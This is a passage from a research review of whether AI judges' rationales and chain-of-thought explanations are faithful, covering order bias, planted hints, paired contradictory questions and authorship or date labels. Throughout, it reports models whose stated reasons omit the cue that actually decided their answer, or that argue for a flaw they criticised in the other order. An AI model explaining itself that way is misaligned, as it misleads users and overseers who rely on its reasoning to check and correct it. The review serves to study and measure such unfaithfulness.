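The result doesn't depend much on which model is the auditor. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 regraded 160 of the rationales, 80 of which Opus 4.7 had graded as exact matches. Gemini agreed on 79 of those 80 but also graded 23 of the other 80 as exact matches. GPT-5.2 agreed on 73 and added 4 of the others. If that sample is typical, Gemini would have put the overall share of exact matches near 89% and GPT-5.2 near 79%.

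Ebadian and colleagues conclude that a model in these cases is usually not choosing the original merely because it comes first. The audit shows that the judges could identify and explain the flaw, but it can't show that the flaw decided the verdict. A judge that always chose the first design and then wrote the best available case against the second would get close to 100% in this audit, although the flaw influenced none of its verdicts. Whenever the original came first, this judge would look for a fault in the tampered copy. The two texts differ in one small passage, so it would find the planted flaw and explain the harm correctly.

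Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on 43% of the pairs, so it is not that judge. But it changed its verdict when the order was swapped more often than any other model in the audit, and it still had one of the highest rates of exact matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict less than a third as often and had a lower rate of exact matches. Selection may explain some of that contrast, because the few pairs on which Gemini changed its verdict are probably harder, and their flaws harder to explain. Still, a model can clearly score high in the audit even if its verdicts depend on order.

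The evidence leaves out the reasoning the judge gave in the order where it was wrong, which exists for each of the 8,781 cases. If that reasoning never mentions the altered passage, the judge probably overlooked the flaw that time, and the rationale from the correct order may well be faithful. If it mentions the passage but calls the problem minor, the judge weighed the flaw differently. If it praises the passage, as with the exclusion rule, the judge's argument changed to fit its verdict. Ebadian and colleagues give examples of judges defending a flaw they had criticised in the other order, but do not count how often this happened. They also took only one sample per order, so some of the changes are due to chance.

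When the original design is in the favoured slot, the judge will usually point to a real flaw in the other design, and fixing it will improve the experiment whatever produced the verdict. But if the tampered copy is in that slot, the judge may recommend the flaw. A researcher who reads a single rationale can't tell which has happened, because in real work nobody has marked one design as the original.

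### Telling the judge that there is a flaw

If the judges can recognise the flaws, reminding them to look should help. Ebadian and colleagues tested this with Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 896 hard pairs of designs that at least one of three strong models had got wrong. In one prompt, they told the judge that one of the designs contained a planted flaw and asked which. In a second, they also named the type of flaw, such as data leakage. In a third, they didn't mention the planted flaw but supplied reviews of both designs, with the criticisms sorted by severity. In a fourth, they combined the reviews with everything in the second prompt.

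Disclosing the flaw raised both-orders accuracy for both models, and naming its type gave the largest further gain. The reviews also helped, especially for Opus 4.7, whose accuracy was highest with everything combined. Gemini's accuracy did not improve further after the type of flaw was named.

The improvement fits the idea that judges detect flaws but give them too little weight when asked an open question. It could also have other causes. The disclosure prompt asks which design is flawed instead of which is sounder, so it changes the question as well as the information. The reviews may mention the flaw outright, in which case the judge no longer has to find it. Failures by these same two models also helped to select the hard pairs, so the models would probably do somewhat better on a second try with the original prompt. If the baseline scores come from the run that selected the pairs, this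 effect accounts for part of the gain. In any case, a person choosing between two real proposals can't tell the judge that exactly one of them is flawed.

On 1,000 of the pairs, every model with an adjustable effort setting also judged more pairs correctly in both orders as it wrote more reasoning tokens, though the gains shrank at the high end. The choice of model mattered more than the effort setting. Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their best. Accuracy in both orders can rise because verdicts become steadier or because fewer pairs are judged wrong twice, so these results don't show how much of the order effect extra reasoning removes.

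### Scoring each design alone

Ebadian and colleagues removed the effect of order by having models rate each design separately, three times, from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as correct when the original had the higher average. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points below its per-order accuracy on the same pairs. Opus 5 was still the best, at 68.8%. Opus 4.6 lost the least, as expected, because order had harmed it the most.

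The two methods also succeed on different pairs, with a correlation between them of 0.17 to 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). A judge given both designs can find the altered passage and assess whether it is a problem, while a judge given only one has to find the weak passage in the whole proposal. Fixed marking criteria written for each pair did not eliminate this disadvantage.

Separate scoring also depends heavily on how strict the judge is. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 1,099 proposals drawn from conference submissions and had them write a detailed justification before calling each one high or low in soundness. Peer reviewers' scores for the full papers served as the standard. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved on average 74% of the proposals that reviewers had rated low. A stricter prompt, which told them to choose "low" unless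 the design was clearly strong, reduced these false approvals to 19.9% but also reduced the share of good proposals they recognised from 91.8% to 36.2%.

GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the strict prompt. It had approved 74.6% of the 641 good ones under the ordinary prompt, so it justified opposite verdicts on about 478 proposals whose text had not changed. This is less damning than a verdict that changes with presentation order, because an instruction to be strict is a legitimate reason to reject more. A weakness that is tolerable under one standard can be disqualifying under a stricter one. But a justification that lists only the weakness would omit the instruction that made it a reason for rejection.

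## Reasoning that arrives at option A, and the dispute over unmentioned influences

Researchers first became suspicious of such omissions after experiments that used multiple-choice questions, not judging tasks. Because the correct answers were known, experimenters could push a model toward a wrong option and then read its justification.

### Worked examples that always end in (A)

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long superseded, multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Each prompt began with several example questions and their answers, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). The models then wrote out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering a new question. They often picked (A) and gave detailed reasons for it, even when it was wrong, but never mentioned the pattern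 in the examples. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% when prompts favoured wrong answers.

In a follow-up co-written with Turpin, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 a question about oil spills. With a neutral prompt, the model reasoned that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supported option (A). When the prompt favoured (B), it reasoned that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients overall. A reader who saw only the second argument could not tell that the prompt had influenced it.

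Chua and colleagues tested nine such biases. The one most like the always-(A) pattern put a black square beside each correct answer in the worked examples and beside a wrong option in the new question. This raised the share of answers choosing that wrong option by 52 percentage points. The researchers then read 1,040 responses that had followed a bias. For most of the biases, they found no mention of the bias, and GPT-3.5 acknowledged a user's suggestion in only 4% of cases.

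### The same comparison asked both ways

Few people write prompts like these, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, planted no cues. They asked models to compare two things, such as whether film X came out later than film Y, and asked the reverse question in a separate conversation. One answer has to be yes and the other no. This resembles a swap test, except that a consistent model should change its answer when the order changes.

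Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. That reasoning implies that the salt flat lies south of the river, but when asked whether it does, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it reasoned that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense.

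Arcuschin and colleagues put 4,834 pairs of questions to each model, with ten responses per question. They called a pair unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned at least 5% toward yes or toward no.
- The correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean.

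The last two conditions tie each failure to a general lean, so that an isolated mistake about one film does not count.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

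The last figure represents just two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues improved their filter for ambiguous questions, which lowered the range from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining material is ambiguous. This is higher than the best models' rates, so ambiguity may account for some of their failures, but it can't account for most of GPT-4o-mini's.

Longer reasoning did not always reduce unfaithfulness. The extended-thinking result in the table is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and the model sometimes declined to answer for lack of information. With 64,000 tokens, it declined less often, sometimes made up reasons for answering yes or no, and had a slightly higher rate of unfaithful pairs.

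A contradictory pair doesn't prove that the model settled on an answer and then looked for reasons, because rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs (a median of 52% across models), the model changed a fact, such as a release date, but not its type of argument. If it recalled the wrong date, the reasoning was mistaken but faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues doubt that faulty recall is the whole explanation, partly because they found traces of the model's lean toward one answer inside the model before it began to reason. In a median of 18% of the pairs, the model kept its facts and changed only the argument, as with the river and the salt flat, and faulty recall can't explain those pairs.

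### Counting mentions of a hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, went back to planted cues but tested reasoning models, which learn in training to write long chains of thought before they reply. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model answered each question without a hint and again with one. If its answer changed to the hinted option, the experimenters treated the hint as used and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it:

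acknowledgment rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that changed to the hinted option)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of the hints it used and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, as Barez and colleagues report.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, had already compared reasoning models with ordinary ones by adding to the prompt that a Stanford professor favoured one option. One question asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. QwQ-32B-Preview normally gave the right answer, Mississippian, but switched to Hohokam when the prompt said that the professor had chosen it. In one response it wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another it stated that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and did not mention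 the professor. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of its switched answers, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base.

Larger replications followed in 2026. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that changed to the hinted option. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

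Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested eleven models in December 2025 and found that they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials containing it. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But these trials include those where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. An explanation can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model ignored, so GPT-5.2's 2.0% does not measure unfaithfulness.

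DeepSeek-R1 appears in all four studies, and its results show how much the rate depends on the test.

| Study | Answers counted | What counts as acknowledgment | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Changed to the professor's option | Reasoning describes the cue's influence | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues | Changed to the hinted option | Reasoning acknowledges the hint, on a narrower definition than Young's | 39% |
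| Mehta | All answers to hinted questions | Response contains hint-related words | 32.3% |
| Young | Changed to the hinted option | Another model finds that the reasoning depends on the hint | 74.8% |

Both figures are for DeepSeek-R1, so the rise from 39% to 74.8% is not evidence of progress. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, the broader definition and possible updates to the model. Comparisons within one study are safer. In Young's data, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged more hints than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged more than the older QwQ-32B (68.3% against 56.3%). Young's second method of classifying the responses gave different rates, but the newer model was still ahead in both pairs, and Qwen3.5-27B's lead over QwQ-32B grew from 12 points to 32. Newer models in these two families probably acknowledge hints more often, though the size of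 the improvement is uncertain.

All these rates depend on which text the reader sees. Many users see only the reply, not the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its replies.

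The search probably exaggerates the difference. Its word lists include "consistent" for one hint and "evaluation" for another, and a chain of thought of several thousand tokens may contain such words for unrelated reasons. But false matches in the replies would only make them look more open about the hint, so GPT-OSS-120B's zero is hard to dismiss. Someone who reads only its replies would rarely, if ever, learn about the hint.

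### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. They argue that a language model computes in many places at once, so any account of this in ordinary sentences has to compress it. Reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete but still describe other parts of the process correctly. They agree that counting how often a model mentions the hint is a useful test of what it reports, but they don't think it measures faithfulness.

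They support this with three kinds of experiment, mostly on models of three to eight billion parameters. The first applies other tests to chains of thought that are unfaithful by a hint count. In one test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the text had contributed to it. By this test, more than 20% of the chains were faithful in many settings, and as many as 60% were for one small Llama model with the black-square hint.

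In the second experiment, they sampled many responses to the same question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses names the hint. They call this faithful@k. If c of n sampled responses name the hint, then for one question:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the hint shaped the reasoning throughout, even when the model didn't mention it in a given response. But the formula can only rise or stay level as k grows. If the model independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each response, it would do so at least once in sixteen responses 89% of the time, so we would also expect this result from a model that usually omits the hint. The relevant figure is faithful@1, because a person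 who asks for one explanation sees only one response.

Their stronger evidence comes from splitting the hint's effect in two. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads prompt x followed by chain of thought c. Write x_h for the prompt with the hint, and c_h for a chain of thought that the model wrote after reading the hint but that doesn't name it. Then, averaged over questions:

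direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect is measured by placing reasoning written with the hint after a prompt that contains no hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a 10% chance with the original prompt and reasoning, 30% if only the hint is added, and 55% if only the reasoning is replaced. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 45. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every small model and task tested, so some of the hint's influence on the answer passed through the reasoning.

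This refutes the claim that reasoning which omits a hint is always post-hoc, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is a good explanation. An argument that oil spills feed plants could well move a model toward option (B), even in a prompt that no longer favours (B). The argument would then be part of the cause of the answer, but the reader still wouldn't know why the model argued that way.

Barez and colleagues include completeness in their definition of faithfulness. An explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate, but need not report every internal computation. They accept Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

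This dispute is partly about the word "faithful" and partly about whether the omitted factor is a detail. In these tests it usually isn't, because the experimenters count only answers that changed when they added the hint. A summary can leave out a great deal and still mention what changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava could fairly respond that the question and the model's knowledge also contributed to the answer, and that requiring mention of the hint ranks one cause above the others. But a reader who wants to know why the answer changed needs to know about the hint, because that is the cause that differed.

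*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures an explanation's faithfulness by how much it improves an observer's predictions of the model's answers to related questions. By this measure, an omission matters to the extent that it leads to wrong predictions, whether one calls the explanation unfaithful or incomplete. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which a model's reasoning gives no false cause but leaves out so much that nobody could predict the model's action from that reasoning.

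Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that detecting an influence is another separate task. In one of their tests, a monitoring model read the reasoning and correctly distinguished answers that a hint had changed from answers it had not. A rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the reasoning was informative.

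### From exam questions to judges

Calling a rationale merely incomplete is a weak defence when the slot determined the judge's verdict. Most of the judge's processing may well have concerned wax, hinges and humidity, so the rationale could accurately report most of what happened. But the reader wants to know why one answer won, and a rationale that omits the deciding factor is misleading about that even if everything in it is true. The defence works better when one answer is clearly stronger and the slot only added to its lead.

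False statements are a less useful warning sign in judging than in exams. A model that defends a wrong exam answer often has to get a fact wrong, as QwQ-32B-Preview did about the Hohokam, and an informed reader can catch the error. Arcuschin and colleagues note that unfaithfulness is harder to detect where several valid arguments exist, as is normal when a judge compares two competent answers.

The acknowledgment rates don't carry over, because they vary so much with the cue. A model can openly discuss a professor's opinion as a kind of evidence, but a black square or a position is no reason to choose an answer. In Chua and Evans's tests, the three reasoning models described the professor's influence in 47% to 68% of switched answers, but the black square's in only 17% to 35%. Taking more samples from Zaman and Srivastava's small models hardly increased mentions of the squares. A slot resembles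 the square, while a label that names an expert resembles the professor, so a judge is probably more likely to acknowledge the label than the slot. Researchers have also tested such labels directly on judges.

One of Young's hints moved a wrong option to (A) without adding any text. It changed the answer to that option in only 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. These models were therefore fairly resistant to the kind of bias toward (A) that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 had shown, though Young's version had no worked examples to establish a pattern. Exam questions also have one right answer, and position has more influence when the options are close.

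Random answer changes are easier to mistake for effects of a cue when there are two options than when there are four. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time without any cue. On a four-option exam, a random change can land on any of three other options, so only some of these changes land on the hinted one. When a judge chooses between two answers, every random change away from the uncued answer lands on the cued one. An experimenter who attributes all of these changes to the cue will fault some rationales for omitting an influence that did not exist. The same-order repeat gives an estimate of how many rationales this affects.

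Training can also encourage the omission. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses that had both followed a cue, only one of which acknowledged it. GPT-4o gave higher scores to the responses that did not mention the cue. Chua and Evans had no access to companies' actual reward models, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests how a model trained on such scores could learn not to mention the cue.

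Training a model against a cue works, but the benefit may not extend to position bias. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to reason the same way whether or not a user had suggested an answer. This reduced the effect of such suggestions by 86% on new tasks, and the effect of eight other biases by an average of 37%. One of the eight was position bias in judging. When the order of two responses was swapped, GPT-3.5 changed its preference 51% of the time before the training and 49% after. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because a swap adds no biasing text to the prompt for the model to learn to ignore.

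## Labels that name an answer's author or date

Labels are simpler to study than slots because the experimenter can leave both answers where they are and change only a sentence about them. In the door example, one prompt would date the wax answer to 2025 and the hinge answer to 1950, and a second would swap the dates but keep the slots, letters and advice the same. If the judge's preference changed, the cause would be either the dates or chance.

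In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested such labels with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations that people wrote for questions on Reddit, and 100 pairs from LitBench, a collection of short stories. Below each pair, they added one invented sentence about each answer, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)". Others credited an answer to a human author, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. The judge had to return the number of the better response and a brief explanation.

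On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first response in 72 of 100 pairs when that response was dated 2025, and in 42 when it was dated 1950. This 30-point difference is the verdict shift rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 58 to 42, a shift of 16 points. Authorship labels had smaller effects. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18 points when one answer was labeled as an expert's and the other's source as unknown, and by 7 when the expert label was replaced with a human one.

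The second measure is the cue acknowledgment rate, the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label. It was zero for both judges, both collections and every label. The rationales discussed clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

### Two definitions of one rate

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Both papers define the shift rate in their text as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but in their tables it is the difference in how often the first response wins. Some of the rates in the tables are negative, which a share can't be.

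Let a be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer dated 2025 both times, and b the share on which it picks the answer dated 1950 both times. Then:

share of changed verdicts = a + b

difference in first-response wins = a − b

The two agree only if every change goes the same way. For GPT-4o's 72 and 42, a − b is 30 points, but the share of changed verdicts could be anywhere from 30% to 86%. (It can't be higher, because the answer dated 1950 won only 28 times in the first arrangement, so b is at most 28%.)

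A large tabulated shift can therefore be used as a minimum estimate of the label's effect. A shift near zero is harder to interpret. For gender labels, the tabulated shifts ran from about −6 to +4 points, and Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to them. But a judge that favoured the woman's answer on 20 pairs and the man's on another 20 would also produce a shift of zero. The figures show only that these judges had no consistent preference for one gender. With 100 pairs, small shifts may also be due to chance. If four verdicts changed by chance, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

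### Large shifts and few mentions

The table gives LitBench results for three kinds of label. Shifts are in percentage points toward the label named first, and mentions are the share of all rationales that refer to the label.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950: shift | Mentions | Educated over uneducated: shift | Mentions | Human over language model: shift | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% | 16 | 0% |
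| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% | 7 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% | 25 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% | 11 | 0% |

The clearest case is Claude 3 Haiku with dates. Its shift of 71 points means that it preferred whichever story was dated 2025 on at least 71 of the 100 pairs. It wrote two rationales for each of those pairs, at least 142 in all, and none mentioned a date, even though the date decided the verdicts.

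Qwen3-235B mentioned the date much more often, in 57% of its rationales on ELI5, with a shift of 32 points. But this rate counts all rationales, whereas the best hint experiments on exam questions count only the answers that a hint changed. A shift of 32 points guarantees only that the date decided at least 32 pairs, which produced 64 rationales. Of Qwen3-235B's 200 rationales, 86 did not mention the date. The published rate can't rule out that all 64 were among them, though nothing suggests that they were.

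The same arithmetic gives a firm result when the shift is large and mentions are few. On LitBench, Qwen3-235B followed the education label on at least 74 pairs, which account for 148 of its 200 rationales. Only 26 of the 200 mentioned education, so at least 122 of the 148 (82%) left out the label that decided the verdict.

Judges can also mention a label that has no steady influence on their choices. On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales and Gemma 3 27B in 25%, while their shifts were −3 and 0 points. Some of those mentions may have been refusals to consider the label. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) includes a rationale of this kind. The prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the second answer, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that popularity does not measure accuracy and chose the first. Counting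 mentions would not distinguish this rationale from one that cited the majority as a reason.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which measures how often reasoning models acknowledge a bias, similarly warns that a mention may reflect general verbal caution and doesn't show that the bias affected the answer. The count also depends on the method. On 50 responses labelled by hand, a model used as a grader agreed with the human labels on 49 and a keyword search agreed on 45. In all five of its errors, the search counted a mention where there was none. Neither paper by Marioriyad and colleagues explains how mentions were identified, but a method that finds too many can't account for rates of zero.

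Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, while mentions of the label fell from 10% to 2%. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on labels when the criteria are open-ended. The drop in mentions may have a simpler cause. An explanation of a scientific fact from 1950 could be out of date, so a judge can reasonably cite its age against it, whereas a story doesn't become worse by being old. Similarly, in the exam experiments, the professor's opinion was a reasonable thing to cite and the black square was not.

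The judge was not clearly wrong to follow the date on ELI5. The label was false, but the judge had no way to detect that, and the prompt did not tell it to ignore dates. The prompt told it to consider correctness and clarity and to explain itself briefly, which left little room for remarks about the author. A prompt that asked for every influence on the verdict might have produced more mentions of the labels. That would excuse some of the omissions, but someone reading the usual short rationale would still lack that information.

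Neither paper reports results for the same pairs without labels, so it is unclear whether the date 2025 helped an answer or the date 1950 harmed it. The judges are also old. The six in the second paper date from 2024 and 2025, and Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even then.

### True, flipped and empty labels

Tapwal and colleagues, whose definition of a cue-invariant judge came up earlier, did include a run without labels. Their judges were five small open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries under five conditions:

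- In the blind condition, the summaries had no labels.
- In the true condition, one summary carried the label "LLM" and the other "TradML", which stands for an older kind of program that copies key sentences out of the document.
- In the flipped condition, the two labels changed places.
- In the placebo condition, the summaries carried badges that sounded credible but gave no information.
- In the reveal-after condition, the judge decided with flipped labels, then saw the true ones and decided again.

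In most of these tests, the same language model had written both summaries, so that the judge would have little to go on except the labels. This meant that half of even the "true" labels were false. When two people checked 100 of the pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

To measure the effect on verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues compare each condition with the blind one and split the change into three parts. L is the rise in verdicts for the summary that the label favours, O is the rise in verdicts for the other summary, and T is the rise in ties. A part that falls counts as zero. Their anchoring score is the label's share of the total:

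anchoring = L / (L + O + T)

For example, Llama 3.1 8B preferred summary 1 in 47% of pairs without labels and in 86% with true labels. L is 0.39, O and T are zero, and the score is 1. A rise of one percentage point would also give a score of 1, so L has to be reported with the score.

With the ordinary prompt, which asks for a verdict and a short explanation, all five judges scored 1 under true labels. Under flipped labels, where the favoured summary is summary 2, they scored about 0. The reason for this odd result is visible in the table, which shows how often each judge preferred summary 1. The last two columns give the general shift and the label effect, calculated with the method used earlier to separate slot from name. The general shift is the average of the true and flipped columns minus the blind column, and the label effect is half the difference between the true and flipped columns.

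| Judge | Blind | True | Flipped | Placebo | General shift | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% | 36 points | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% | 34 points | 5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 45 points | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% | 29 points | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 49 points | 0 |

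Every judge still favoured summary 1 after the labels were exchanged, although judges that followed the labels should have moved to summary 2. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time, so a label effect could not appear in their verdicts, but Qwen2.5's verdicts could easily have shifted and stayed at exactly 75%. On these figures, the presence of labels had a large effect and their wording had little or none. The placebo badges complicate this, because they moved four judges toward summary 1 and Qwen2.5 strongly toward summary 2.

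However, the labels on screen may never have changed places. The paper's method section describes the flipped labels as inverted, but its account of the results describes summary 1 as still labelled "LLM". If the labels stayed put, the flipped condition repeated the true one, and the judges may have been following the label all along. One passage in the paper reports negligible anchoring under flipped labels, and another reports strong anchoring. Either way, adding labels changed these judges' verdicts a great deal, but the experiment doesn't establish that they followed the authorship given in the labels.

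Other figures raise doubts. For Mistral under flipped labels, the counts imply a shift of 45 points from the blind condition, but a separate breakdown in the paper gives 25. With the ordinary prompt, all twenty counts of verdicts for summary 1 are multiples of ten. This would be very unlikely if each count came from 1,000 separate verdicts, so they may be percentages from a smaller sample. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The margin of error on a figure near 50% would be about 3 points with 1,000 pairs and 10 points with 100. The shifts in the table are larger than either margin, except for the label effects of 5 and 10 points.

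A control that Lukassen and colleagues used would help here. They compared notes that gave an assistant's identity, such as "Female" or "Refugees", with a neutral note that called it a software engineer. They report the comparison for eight models that return a probability for each answer and write no text. The identity notes changed a median of 3% of verdicts and the neutral note 4%, beyond the changes seen when the same prompt was repeated. Without the neutral note, the 3% would have looked like the effect of identity.

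### When the verdict stays and the explanation changes

A label can change the judge's explanation even when it doesn't change the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues looked for this in pairs where the judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

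One measure of whether an explanation leans toward the label compares it with a description of each label. The score is 1 if the favoured label's description is closer, 0 if the other's is, and 0.5 if they tie. Mistral averaged about 0.43 and Llama 0.25 to 0.35, while the other three judges stayed at or below 0.10. Tapwal and colleagues take the higher values as signs of alignment with the label. But if labels had no influence and the two descriptions matched ordinary praise of a summary equally well, the average would be 0.5. All the reported values are lower, so explanations were more often closer to the description of the label that was not favoured. Perhaps one description resembles any remark about a summary more than the other does. Scoring the explanations from the blind condition in the same way would have shown what value to expect without labels.

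The other measure is explanation drift, the distance between the explanations written with and without labels:

drift = (1 − cosine) / 2

The reported drift values are 0.75 to 0.81. A drift of 0.78 implies a cosine of 1 − 2 × 0.78 = −0.56, which is very odd for two explanations of the same verdict on the same two summaries. They should share most of their subject and much of their vocabulary, and even two texts on unrelated subjects would usually have a cosine near zero and a drift near 0.5. If the calculation left out the halving, the cosine would be 0.22, which is still low.

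The paper's figures from another test are more believable. When the experimenters padded one summary with redundant text, the drift under the ordinary prompt was 0.14 to 0.18, which corresponds to cosines of 0.64 to 0.72. The value of 0.78 is therefore more likely to be a calculation error than evidence of heavy rewriting. Even a believable drift would need a baseline, because almost any change to a prompt changes some of the words in the reply. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt would provide one.

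### Quoted evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call Proof-Before-Preference. It has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary. Every note must quote or point to the passage that supports it, and the judge may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes are now fixed. Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
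3. The scores are added up to produce the verdict, and the judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

Supplying fixed notes with the four criteria kept verdicts almost constant. Gemma preferred summary 1 in 34 of 1,000 pairs without labels, in 39 with true labels and in 39 with flipped labels. It declared a tie in more than 920 pairs each time, much as the human checkers had done. Naming the criteria without the notes did not keep verdicts constant. Under that prompt, Mistral declared 710 ties without labels but only 76 with true labels, and with true labels it chose summary 1 in 920 pairs.

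In the reveal-after condition, the judges decided with flipped labels and then saw the true ones. They reversed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the ordinary prompt, and 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. Tapwal and colleagues attribute the high rates to the labels.

The counts for Mistral and Zephyr suggest a different cause. Both judges chose summary 1 in every pair under flipped labels, so the verdicts they reversed after the correction, 76% and 82%, must have changed to summary 2 or a tie. Yet both also chose summary 1 in every pair when they saw the true labels from the start, so the correction moved most of their verdicts away from the choice they made under true labels. A judge that was following the labels would have kept choosing summary 1. These judges may instead have treated the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Asking for the verdict again with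 the labels unchanged would separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

The low reversal rates under Proof-Before-Preference are a gain in stability, whatever caused the reversals. They result partly from the method's design, since the final verdict is a sum of scores based on fixed notes.

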